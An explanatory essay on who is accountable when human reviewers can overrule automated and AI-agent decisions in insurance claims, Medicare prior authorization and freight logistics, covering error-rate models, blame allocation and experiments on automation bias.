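# Human oversight of AI agents in insurance claims and logistics: who is accountable when reviewers can overrule automated decisions

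## How claims and shipping decisions pass between AI agents and staff

Insurers and logistics companies make many decisions, such as whether to pay for an operation, how much a dented car is worth, which trucking company gets a load, and whether to pay compensation for a crushed pallet. Software now proposes many of these decisions and makes some of them itself. Companies usually keep a reviewer in the process, a person with authority to confirm, change or reverse an automated decision. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the automated decision with a different one.

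Most of the controversy concerns adverse decisions, which go against the person affected, such as a denied claim, a reduced payment or a suspended account. Accountability is the duty to explain a wrong decision and bear the consequences, and legal liability is one form of it. The vendor that built the software, the deployer (the insurer, broker, carrier or platform that uses it) and the reviewer who let the decision through may each be accountable. Determining their shares requires knowing who could have changed what, and when, which depends on how claims and shipments are ordinarily handled.

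### Rules, models and agents

Three kinds of software do this work, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed rule is an if-then statement that a person wrote in advance, such as "if the patient has this diagnosis, approve this test." *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), from the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress on Medicaid, defines algorithms in roughly this way. A predictive model finds patterns in past cases and forecasts an outcome, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent. Somebody still has to choose the score at which the forecast triggers an action. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out several steps of a task itself. It can read the medical record, look up the policy, ask for a missing document, write the letter and issue the decision, and it may use rules and predictive models in doing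 so.

A reviewer can read a fixed rule line by line, but rules can still cause harm. A patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm led to denials of care for large numbers of people. A predictive model typically gives the reviewer a score and little of the reasoning behind it. An agent adds another difficulty because a mistake in an early step, such as misreading a fax, carries into every later step, and the final letter can be wrong even when it is coherent.

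Fixed rules are still the most common of the three in Medicaid. MACPAC's interviewees disagreed about whether regulation of "AI" should cover them. Some feared that a broad definition would burden basic tools. Advocates for patients and doctors wanted fixed rules included, and the coding error gives their view some support.

### A health claim

Health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they decide before treatment whether to cover it. This is one part of utilization review, which assesses whether care is medically necessary and can also happen during or after treatment. Private insurers disclose little about their internal steps, but the US government has published the steps for one pilot program, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Since January 1, 2026, private technology companies have reviewed a short list of procedures in six states for traditional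 Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lists what the companies must do.

A doctor who wants to cover a patient's chronic wound with a skin substitute can ask for approval first or treat the patient first. To ask for approval, the doctor sends a request by fax, mail or online portal. The company checks that the patient, the doctor and the procedure all belong to the program. If the patient's Medicare number is invalid or the billing details are missing, the company dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment, and the doctor has to submit a new one.

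If a request passes this check, the company assesses whether the records show that the treatment meets Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS expects the companies to use both "enhanced technology" and clinicians for this, but does not specify which does what. It sets an express condition only for refusals, requiring a clinician to conduct a medical review before a company issues a "non-affirmation", the program's term for a refusal in advance. An approval is valid for 120 days. The company can also approve the first area of graft and refuse the additional area, since each has its own billing code. The company usually has three days to decide, or two if delay could endanger the patient's life or health.

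After a refusal, the doctor has several ways to get a person to review the case. The doctor may resubmit the request as often as necessary, or ask to speak with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. That conversation must lead to a decision within 24 hours. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare, and appeal the denial through the ordinary Medicare process. The formal appeal is therefore available only to someone willing to go ahead with the treatment after learning that Medicare will refuse to pay.

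If a doctor treats a patient before the company has reviewed the case, the same company reviews the claim afterward. The regional contractor that processes Medicare claims suspends the bill, and the company asks for the medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. The company then has three days to decide. If no records arrive, the contractor denies the claim, again without anyone considering the medical question.

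Private health insurance works in much the same way. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, separates decisions about medical necessity from administrative ones, such as whether the plan excludes a kind of care. Privately insured patients can appeal to the insurer and then ask an independent body for an external review.

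Software also prepares the file, and so determines what the next person to handle it reads. States told MACPAC that they use generative AI to turn faxed requests into searchable documents, pull structured data out of free text and summarize clinical reviewers' notes when answering appeals.

### A property claim

When a driver reports an accident through an app and uploads photographs of a crumpled car door, software can assign the claim to an adjuster (the employee who investigates and values losses), estimate the damage from the images and propose a payment.

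The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state insurance regulators, asked auto insurers about this division of labor some years ago. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*, 96 companies used claims models mostly as an information source for adjusters. Fifty-eight used them to assign claims and 55 to evaluate images of the damage. Nine used models to approve claims, and none used them to deny claims. But 50 used them to determine settlement amounts, which deserves more attention than the lack of automated denials because a payment that is too low is an adverse decision for the driver, even though the insurer records the claim as approved.

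Insurers also run fraud detection alongside the valuation. In a separate survey of home insurers, NAIC found that fraud models mostly referred claims for further investigation, and that most of these referral models supported a human decision. A referral does not deny the claim, but the driver may have to wait for payment during the investigation. Coverager, a trade publication, describes a tool called Voltaire that drafts the insurer's letter, while the insurer's staff decide the coverage position and approve what is sent.

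The adjuster can inspect the car, change the valuation, or reopen the claim if the garage finds damage behind the door. A driver who still disagrees can ask the insurer to reconsider, complain to the state regulator, or sue. Many policies also let each side appoint an appraiser if they dispute only the amount. Property insurance has no general equivalent to the independent external review available in health insurance.

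### A freight load

Freight has no public manual like the one for WISeR. Private contracts govern most of the steps, so firms divide the work between software and staff differently. A common arrangement follows.

A manufacturer in Ontario has a truckload of car parts to send to a warehouse in Ohio and hires a freight broker, a firm that arranges transport without owning the trucks. The broker's software screens carriers by fixed rules, which require a valid operating license, enough insurance and an acceptable safety record. A predictive model estimates the going price. An AI agent can then write to several carriers, negotiate within a price limit and book one. The broker's staff can raise the limit, pick a different carrier or clear one that the screening has blocked. A carrier blocked by mistake may never learn that the load existed.

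Next, software proposes the truck's route, border crossing and delivery slot, and updates them as traffic changes. A dispatcher can redirect the truck, and the driver can object to a route or schedule that looks unsafe, as long as somebody is there to answer.

At the border, the importer or a licensed customs broker must declare what the goods are, where they come from and what they are worth. Software can suggest the tariff code from the product description, and the broker's staff can change it before filing. After filing, they can correct the entry until the customs agency finalizes the duty, and the importer then has 180 days to file a protest. If an officer holds the truck because of a wrong code or a missing document, the officer will release it after receiving a corrected form, but the truck will be hours or days late.

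A warehouse worker finds two crushed pallets and notes the damage on the delivery receipt. The owner of the goods files a claim against the carrier. Software can read the receipt, photographs and invoice, check the claim against the contract's deadlines and liability cap, and draft an offer or a refusal. The carrier's claims staff can change either draft. If they refuse the claim, the owner can send better evidence, negotiate or go to court.

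### Where the reviewer stands

Across these three cases a person can stand in four places.

In prior review, no decision takes effect until a person agrees to it. The WISeR clinician does this for refusals. A person can also handle escalated cases, as the broker's staff do when every carrier quotes above the agent's price limit. The software settles the routine cases, and the reviewer sees only what it passes on. A third reviewer may monitor denial rates, late deliveries or a sample of letters without handling individual files, and can change a threshold or switch the system off. A fourth hears appeals, often with evidence that nobody had the first time, but sees only the cases in which someone had the energy to complain.

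*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for describing human oversight, developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The framework separates the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. Oversight is a four-step loop in which the overseer monitors the system's output, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and, if so, intervenes. The intervention changes the task, and monitoring starts again.

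The loop shows how many ways oversight can fail. To monitor a proposed refusal of the skin graft, the reviewing clinician needs the wound measurements in the file, has to notice them, and has to understand what they imply under the coverage criteria. Gaube and colleagues call these requirements information availability, detection and interpretation. To intervene, the clinician needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. It isn't feasible for a reviewer who has full authority but only four minutes per file. If the file lacks the measurements, the review fails at the monitoring stage, even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

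The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight stops or changes single outputs before they do harm, and includes prior review and the handling of escalated cases. Systemic oversight uses totals collected over days or weeks to guide retraining or redesign, which corresponds to the role of the person who monitors the flow. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Appeals are hard to place because they concern single decisions, as real-time oversight does, but arrive after the decision has taken effect. They help systemic oversight only if someone counts the reversals and looks for what they have in common.

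WISeR is a fair example of the compliance layer at work. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports, from records disclosed through a lawsuit, that CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, in March 2026 about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". A clinician was supposed to have reviewed each of those denials already, but a pattern across many files is hard to see from any one of them. CMS can respond to poor performance with a corrective action plan, withheld payment or removal from the program.

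The framework has had little testing. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on insurance claims or freight. They used it to describe oversight on paper and did not measure whether that oversight prevents errors. The hiring case revealed a problem: two people both held the oversight role, so each could assume that the other was checking. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI systems interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. The price limit on the broker's booking agent is a modest example.

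### The one-sided gate

Health insurers have largely settled on one mixture of these positions. Software may approve a request alone, but it must refer any request it cannot approve to a person, and only a person may deny it. States and health plans that automate these decisions told MACPAC that they work this way, and several states now require it by law. The practice is not universal, however. In a 2025 NAIC report on health insurers, summarized in KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68 percent of companies selling individual medical policies were using or exploring AI for approvals, and 12 percent were doing so for denials.

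The reasoning behind the gate is sensible. Insurers approve most requests anyway, and Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that the clear cases therefore suit automation, which leaves medical reviewers more time for the hard ones. A mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, whereas a mistaken denial can leave the patient without treatment.

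To illustrate the gate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 900 meet the coverage criteria. The software approves 800, including 20 that should have failed, and refers the other 200 to a clinician. Of those referred, 120 meet the criteria and 80 do not. A perfect clinician approves the 120 and denies the 80, but the 20 wrongful approvals go unreviewed. A clinician who denies every referral as a formality adds 120 wrongful denials to those 20 errors. In both cases, the insurer can truthfully say that a person made every denial.

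So the gate guarantees a signature but not a careful review. Mello and colleagues call weak review a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They are particularly worried that if an AI tool has assembled the evidence and written up the case for refusal, the clinician may start with a view of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without such a summary, and they accept that this will save less time. Financial incentives may also encourage refusals. Hanson reports that the WISeR companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim, although a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

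Other errors never reach a human reviewer. The WISeR company that dismisses a request over an invalid number has not denied it on medical grounds, and one state told MACPAC that its system automatically issues administrative denials, such as for incomplete requests, and tells the provider to resubmit. In both cases the patient has no approval. Partial approvals can also escape review, because a system that grants ten of twenty requested therapy sessions has approved part of the request. MACPAC wants federal guidance to treat any authorization for less than the doctor requested as a decision that needs a qualified person. And if the coverage criteria are wrong, the software and the clinician will make the same mistake.

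It is unknown how much harm goes undetected. According to MACPAC, no study has yet compared rates of denial or wrongful denial with and without automation.

Outside health insurance, human review of denials is looser or missing. When an auto insurer's model sets a low settlement, the decision passes review because it counts as an approval. A freight broker's screening rules can reject a carrier without anyone checking the decision. The carrier then loses one load, or many if the rule is wrong and stays in place.

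### What a later correction can undo

Where a reviewer should sit in the process depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse the decision afterwards. Errors about money are easy to reverse. If an insurer underpays for the car door or a carrier wrongly refuses the claim for the crushed pallets, a later payment with interest repairs most of the damage, provided the claimant could afford to wait. Appeals can therefore correct many of these errors, including a contractor's denial of a Medicare bill after treatment, since the patient has already had the care.

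When an insurer refuses coverage before treatment, a patient may have gone weeks with an untreated wound by the time an appeal restores the coverage. KLRD notes that a federal court in Minnesota let patients sue UnitedHealthcare without first exhausting the Medicare appeals process, because of the potential for irreparable harm.

Freight decisions become harder to reverse as a shipment progresses. Until pickup, the broker can cancel a bad booking with a phone call and perhaps a fee. Once the truck has left, a dispatcher can turn it around, but the time, fuel and delivery slot are lost. A factory that stopped its line because it lacked parts can't recover the lost shift. For a load of fresh fish, it may be too late for a useful override well before the truck reaches the border.

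It seems to follow that a person should check irreversible decisions beforehand and leave reversible ones to appeals, although checking takes time and can itself cause harm where delay is harmful. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients described the WISeR trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, in which hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone, for procedures they used to finish within roughly two weeks. The survey comes from one trade association and covers only its own side of the dispute. CMS's letters to the contractors confirm backlogs but do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision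 letter, some for 23 days, against a deadline of three.

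## Theory: when overruling helps and who is responsible

A reviewer who can overrule software can correct its mistakes but can also replace correct decisions with wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if the first happens more often than the second. That depends on three numbers: the software's error rate, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

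### Corrected errors and new ones

Let e be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and f the chance that a reviewer reverses a right one. Reviewers miss some of the software's errors, which leaves e(1 − d), and they reverse some right decisions, which adds (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the rate would be e, so review helps only if ed exceeds (1 − e)f.

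Suppose an insurer's software proposes 10,000 denials, of which 500 (5 percent) are wrong and 9,500 are correct because the requests fail the criteria. Reviewers catch 300 of the wrongful denials (60 percent) and miss 200. Whether overruling reduces the total number of errors then depends on how many of the correct denials they also overturn.

| | f = 2% | f = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials missed | 200 | 200 |
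| Correct denials reversed | 190 | 380 |
| Total errors after review | 390 | 580 |
| Total overrides | 490 | 680 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 61% | 44% |

Errors fall from 500 to 390 in one case and rise to 580 in the other. An insurer that counted only its corrections would report 300 successes in both cases. The last row gives a simpler test, since review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. An insurer can check this by having independent experts re-examine a sample of overrides, although this won't show how many wrongful denials the reviewers missed.

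More accurate software makes it harder for a reviewer to reduce errors. With e at 5 percent and d at 60 percent, review breaks even when f is about 3.2 percent. If an upgrade cuts e to 1 percent and d stays the same, the break-even point drops to 0.6 percent, and a reviewer who was useful before the upgrade may now do harm. Reducing errors is easier when the software refers only its doubtful cases. In the earlier illustration of the one-sided gate, 120 of 200 referred requests met the coverage criteria. If the insurer treated every referral as a proposed denial, e would be 60 percent, and even a reviewer who tossed a coin would cut the errors from 120 to 100.

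The formula's weakest point is that it treats d and f as fixed. People may check less carefully once they come to trust a system, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### What mistakes and reviewing time cost

Counting errors treats a wrongful denial and a wrongful payment as equally bad, which few patients would accept. Let W be the cost of a wrongful denial, P the cost of a wrongful payment and k the cost of reviewing one file. Review of proposed denials is then worth doing if

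edW − (1 − e)fP > k

In the worse column of the table, errors rise to 580. If a wrongful denial costs $6,000 and a wrongful payment $2,000, the 300 corrections save $1.8 million and the 380 mistaken reversals cost $760,000. The net saving is $1.04 million, or $104 per file, so review that costs less than $104 per file is worthwhile here even though it increases the number of errors.

Whether human review has a net benefit depends heavily on whose costs are counted. The insurer loses money on wrongful payments, but the patient bears most of the harm from a wrongful denial. If each wrongful denial costs the insurer only $500 in complaints and paperwork, the same reviewers, with the same accuracy, lose it $610,000 before salaries. The insurer would then have a financial reason to drop the review or discourage reversals. Appeals, fines and lawsuits matter partly because they bring the insurer's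 cost of a wrongful denial closer to the patient's.

Unequal costs also change what a reviewer should do when in doubt. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) derives the rule for a manager deciding whether to hire someone. Applied directly here, the rule is that the reviewer should approve a request whenever the chance that it is valid is at least P/(P + W), which is 25 percent with the costs above. A clinician who thinks a request has a 30 percent chance of meeting the criteria should therefore approve it, even though such approvals will usually be wrong. This means some of the mistaken reversals in the table may be good decisions.

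Reviews take staff time, so a company has reason to be selective. If a review costs $30 and the other figures stay the same, a file is worth reviewing when its chance of error exceeds about 3 percent. The company could send only those files to staff if it can estimate each file's chance of error. The software's confidence score may not provide that estimate, because it may be just as high for a misread fax as for one read correctly.

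### What the reviewer has to know

To combine a high d with a low f, a reviewer must be able to tell wrong decisions from right ones. A reviewer who only reads the software's summary and applies the same criteria may catch a reasoning error but can't notice a fact that the summary omits. Other sources can supply such facts. A clinician can telephone the patient's doctor, an adjuster can look behind a dented door, and a dispatcher may know that a warehouse closes early on Fridays.

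*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) examines when human knowledge improves on an algorithm. In its model, the algorithm recommends a number, such as a price, and a person sets a cap or a floor. If the algorithm recommends $5.10 for a gallon of fuel and the station manager's cap is $5.00, the price becomes $5.00. A cap that is never below the best price can only help. A cap that is sometimes too low also blocks good recommendations, so it helps only if the errors it prevents outweigh the ones it causes.

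The paper's main result is that a human limit usually adds nothing once an algorithm has enough data, because the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best decision while a rule of thumb does not improve. Its conditions can be used to calculate the effect for a car repair. Suppose that bills for a certain kind of door damage have a standard deviation of $1,000, that software estimates the average bill from past repairs, and that an adjuster sets a floor for the estimate that is somewhat too high. With 100 past repairs, the floor still improves the estimate if it is no more than about $71 too high, because it blocks some estimates that are much too low. It can't improve the estimate if it is $100 or more too high. With 10,000 past repairs, these thresholds fall to about $7 and $10, and few adjusters know repair costs that precisely.

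Chen and colleagues find three exceptions in which a person helps no matter how much data the algorithm has. First, the algorithm may lack a relevant fact. Software that learns prices from a firm's own sales and ignores its competitors can charge too much. An employee who matches a rival's lower price then raises revenue, unless the rival's price is itself far too low. Second, the algorithm may assume the wrong relationship, such as that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A manager who stays near the prices that earned the most in the past avoids some of the lost revenue. Third, the data may contain recording errors, which distort an algorithm's estimate more than they distort a simple human rule.

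The proofs of these exceptions cover linear regression, a much simpler method than the models behind an AI agent. The human in them sets a limit in advance and never reads a file. This is closer to the freight broker's price limit on its booking agent, or a minimum settlement for a damaged car, than to a clinician judging a denial. But the exceptions are useful as a list of what to ask about a reviewer. A company that wants its reviewers to improve on the software's decisions should be able to name a fact they have that the software lacks, an assumption they can question, or bad data they can spot. Years of experience are not enough by themselves if the software has learned from the same years of cases.

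The software's recommendations should also depend on what the reviewer already knows. In an online hiring game, McLaughlin and Spiess asked 1,083 people to judge fictional applicants. Participants knew which role each person had applied for, while the software had only a personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, so nobody needed advice about them. Without advice, participants made the right decision 69.5 percent of the time. The advice that would have been most accurate if followed blindly raised this to 76.2 percent. Advice designed only for the sales and communications applicants, about whom participants were unsure, raised it to 81.6 percent. Participants had more information than most claims staff can expect, including a chart of how role and personality combined and an explanation of the algorithm.

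McLaughlin and Spiess also let the software withhold a recommendation, which forces the person to make an active decision. This gives some theoretical support to Mello and colleagues' proposal that clinicians should assess complex requests without an AI-written case for refusal.

### Advice that staff follow only some of the time

Designers often calculate the best decision and recommend it, as if staff would always comply. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) show in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* how this can backfire when one decision affects the next.

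Suppose a dispatcher has always sent trucks through the main border crossing. New software recommends using a smaller crossing and filing a different form, which together would be slightly faster. If the dispatcher accepts the new crossing but files the usual form, the truck gets stuck at the border, which is much worse than following both recommendations or neither.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model such work as a Markov decision process, a chain of decisions in which each action affects the next situation. At every step staff follow the software with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise do what they did before. In one example, which has the same structure as the border crossing, the old practice scores 0.50. The software's plan scores 0.55 if staff follow it completely, but 0.275 if they follow each step half of the time. The plan beats the old practice only when adherence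 is above 95 percent, so a designer who expects lower adherence should recommend the old practice.

At any adherence level between zero and one, partly following the ideal plan can provably do worse than the old practice by any margin. The proof relies on worst cases constructed for the purpose. In a simulation of machine repairs, where the old practice was never to repair anything, ignoring partial adherence reduced the return by at most about 13 percent of what was achievable, and there was no loss once adherence reached 88 percent.

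In the model, advice that takes adherence into account never does worse than the old practice, and its results improve or hold steady as staff follow it more. To calculate this advice, a company needs a good estimate of how often staff comply and what they do when they don't. A freight company can estimate both from its dispatch records if it keeps the recommendation as well as the final decision.

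The result matters less for a queue of separate claims. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when decisions don't affect one another, the best advice doesn't depend on how often people follow it. For example, denying one patient's scan does not change the next patient's file. This no longer holds when an agent handles several steps of the same claim, since a reviewer may change one step and leave the rest of the agent's plan in place.

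This seems to conflict with the hiring game, in which the decisions were also independent and the best advice still depended on the person receiving it. The difference is in why people deviate from advice. In the basic model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, staff return to old habits at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad, while participants in the game ignored advice mostly where they knew better. A company would have to find out which description fits its own reviewers before applying either result.

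Reviewers may not learn from experience how accurate the machine is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker sees the outcome only if they choose to act, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a fully rational decision maker can fail to learn the machine's accuracy and keep overruling it indefinitely. Claims reviewers have a similar problem, because they rarely learn whether a patient needed the care after they uphold a denial.

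### Blame for the errors that remain

Even a good reviewer in the earlier example leaves 390 errors, and somebody has to answer for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the wrong person often gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

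Her cases come from nuclear power and aviation, not insurance or freight. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct indicator of the water level and relied on a misleading reading. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take control. The plane crashed into the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

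The rules for certifying autopilots treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed under those rules. An insurer could likewise define its claims software as working correctly whenever a clinician had the opportunity to change the result.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but the case was unresolved when she wrote. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The company had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to intervene. Federal investigators listed Uber's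 inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

But they also found that the driver's failure to watch the road was the main cause. Authorities said she was streaming a television show, and her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. The case therefore only partly fits the pattern of a powerless person taking the blame. The driver could have braked, but Uber had designed a job that depended on one person staying alert while a machine did nearly all the driving. One could think both that the driver deserved a penalty and that Uber was treated too leniently.

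Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had passed before the press reported the accidents. She expects moral crumple zones to arise mostly after sudden, highly publicized events.

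That suggests blame will fall differently in the two industries. If a truck hits a low bridge on a route that an AI agent chose, the driver is at the scene, has visibly made a mistake, and will probably be blamed first. Wrongful claim denials are more like the Therac-25 case because they come to light slowly, over many files, and often through lawyers or regulators who are examining the company. But a single death after a denial could still put one clinician's name in the news. Elish's argument is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not cover legal liability.

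### Green's case against oversight rules

Elish writes about what happens after an accident. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the problem starts earlier, when lawmakers allow an algorithm on the condition that a person supervises it. He surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance, and both manuals and court cases about two controversial risk-scoring tools.

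Green argues that most research shows people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. If so, the policies permit flawed algorithms without fixing them and give the public a false sense of security. Vendors and agencies can then shift accountability to the front-line staff who oversee the algorithms. Rather than let algorithms decide alone, Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

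The first step is an empirical claim. To test it with the error formula, an agency would need to measure d and f for its own reviewers on its own cases, which few of the policies require. The second step depends on what would happen without the rule. Green is thinking of governments, which might reject a controversial algorithm if they could not promise human supervision, but a private insurer usually doesn't need anyone's permission to buy claims software. If a state repealed its rule that only a clinician may deny care, insurers would probably automate more denials, and those denials would lose even the weak check that clinicians provide.

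Green's demand for evidence is easier to apply to private companies than his demand for democratic approval. He notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government, but insurers and freight brokers don't hold public votes on their software. The nearest equivalent would be a state insurance regulator requiring insurers to prove that human review is effective before they rely on it. Freight brokers have no comparable regulator for their booking decisions, although a large customer could write the same requirement into a contract.

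### Conditions for a responsible reviewer

Some of the difficulty disappears if the reviewer actually controls the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the system, the situation and the effects of stepping in. They also need self-control, the ability to direct their own actions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains as acting autonomously and staying focused on the task. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job properly.

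The authority and information a reviewer needs depend on the setting. A dispatcher redirecting a truck may need only a map and a phone, while a clinician reversing a denial needs the full medical record and the authority to approve an expensive treatment.

These conditions overlap with the requirements of Gaube and colleagues. For claims and freight, reviewers need authority, information, time and freedom from penalty. Companies have a strong reason to limit review time, since reviewing 10,000 files takes 667 hours at four minutes each and 3,333 hours at twenty. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's similar complaint that the people who supervise Google's automated decisions on Gmail accounts have tight schedules and many cases.

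Penalties affect the reviewer's intentions. Suppose that in the better column of the table, where review cuts errors from 500 to 390, managers begin to criticize staff who reverse too many denials, and the staff drop half of their overrides at random. Then d falls to 30 percent, f falls to 1 percent, and 445 errors remain. Half of the benefit is lost, although the staff keep their formal authority. Rewards for speed can have the same effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that designers can encourage good intentions by making oversight more satisfying, but concedes that they may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing it badly. A better interface is unlikely to outweigh a bonus that discourages careful review.

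The conditions also help to divide the blame. A clinician who couldn't open the medical record can hardly be blamed for missing what was in it. The manager who withheld access, or who set a limit of four minutes per file, had more control over that error than the person who signed. A clinician who had the record, the authority and the time but approved every denial unread deserves personal blame. Most real cases probably fall between these two, because a reviewer may have enough time on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

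### The company's liability and the reviewer's name

One reply to Elish and Green is that a court can still hold an insurer or a carrier liable, whoever signed the decision. How far the law does so is a separate question. If the company pays for every wrongful denial, it also has a financial reason to give its reviewers enough time and information.

The reply is sound as far as money goes, but the reviewer can still face dismissal, professional discipline or public blame, which are what Elish describes. It also depends on the injured person complaining and being able to show what went wrong. A reviewer's signature may make that harder, because the company can answer that a qualified person examined the case. A patient will struggle to prove otherwise unless the company has kept a record of what the reviewer opened and for how long.

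Another reply is that a named reviewer gives the affected person someone to question, which is valuable even if the error rate stays the same. A patient can ask which records the clinician read and which criterion the request failed. A carrier blocked by a broker's screening can ask which rule blocked it, and may find that its insurance certificate was filed under the wrong name. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four barriers to accountability for computer systems: too many people have a hand in them, everyone accepts bugs as normal, people blame the computer, and firms own software without accepting liability for it. Naming a reviewer makes it harder to blame the computer and gives the complainant one person to start with among the many involved, but it doesn't make the firm that owns the software accept liability.

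Naming a reviewer is also of little use if that person can only repeat the software's explanation. The reviewer has to know the reason for the decision and be able to reopen it, so this reply depends on the same conditions of information and authority.

The two replies work better together, because accountability includes both explaining a decision and bearing its consequences, and different parties can do each. The reviewer can explain the individual decision, since nobody else has looked at the file. The company can bear the consequences, since it chose the software, set the workload and received the savings. Reviewers would still answer for their own carelessness or dishonesty. But a company that gave a reviewer four minutes to read a file could not use that reviewer's signature as its defense.

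## Experiments on people reviewing automated advice

Reviewer accuracy is a constant in the error formula, but experiments can measure it and test whether it changes with the quality of the advice, the workload or the design of the screen. Researchers typically assign people at random to decide cases with or without automated advice, using cases whose right answers they already know.

No published experiment appears to have tested how claims adjusters, insurers' medical reviewers or logistics planners review automated advice. Researchers often test insurance software without the people who would review its output. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), for example, compares an agent's assessments of business insurance applications with experts' answers on curated cases. It warns that underwriters may rely on the agent too much, but does not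 measure whether they do. The nearest evidence comes from people who check figures in documents, read medical images, choose job applicants or predict whether defendants will return to court.

### Accepting wrong advice and discounting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to act on bad advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a valid claim, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

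*Bias in the Loop* tested the task closest to claims work. Its 2,784 participants checked an AI's extracted values against the source tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, much as a claims reviewer might check a summary against a faxed record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of the wrong values when a correction took extra effort, and those who felt more favorably toward AI also corrected fewer.

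If a clinician can uphold a denial with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it, the finding about effort suggests that some wrongful denials will stand for that reason alone. An insurer could instead ask for the same short note for either decision.

How often people follow bad advice depends on who they are and what they are doing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found clear automation bias in about 7 percent of cases, where people made errors they would have been unlikely to make without the AI. The AI still improved their performance overall. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Where experts did a task from their own job, the evidence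 for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

Experts can also give automated advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional information that the AI did not have, or both. The additional information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not, on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same faint shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings. A claims reviewer who reads a file and then an AI summary of it could easily count the same evidence twice.

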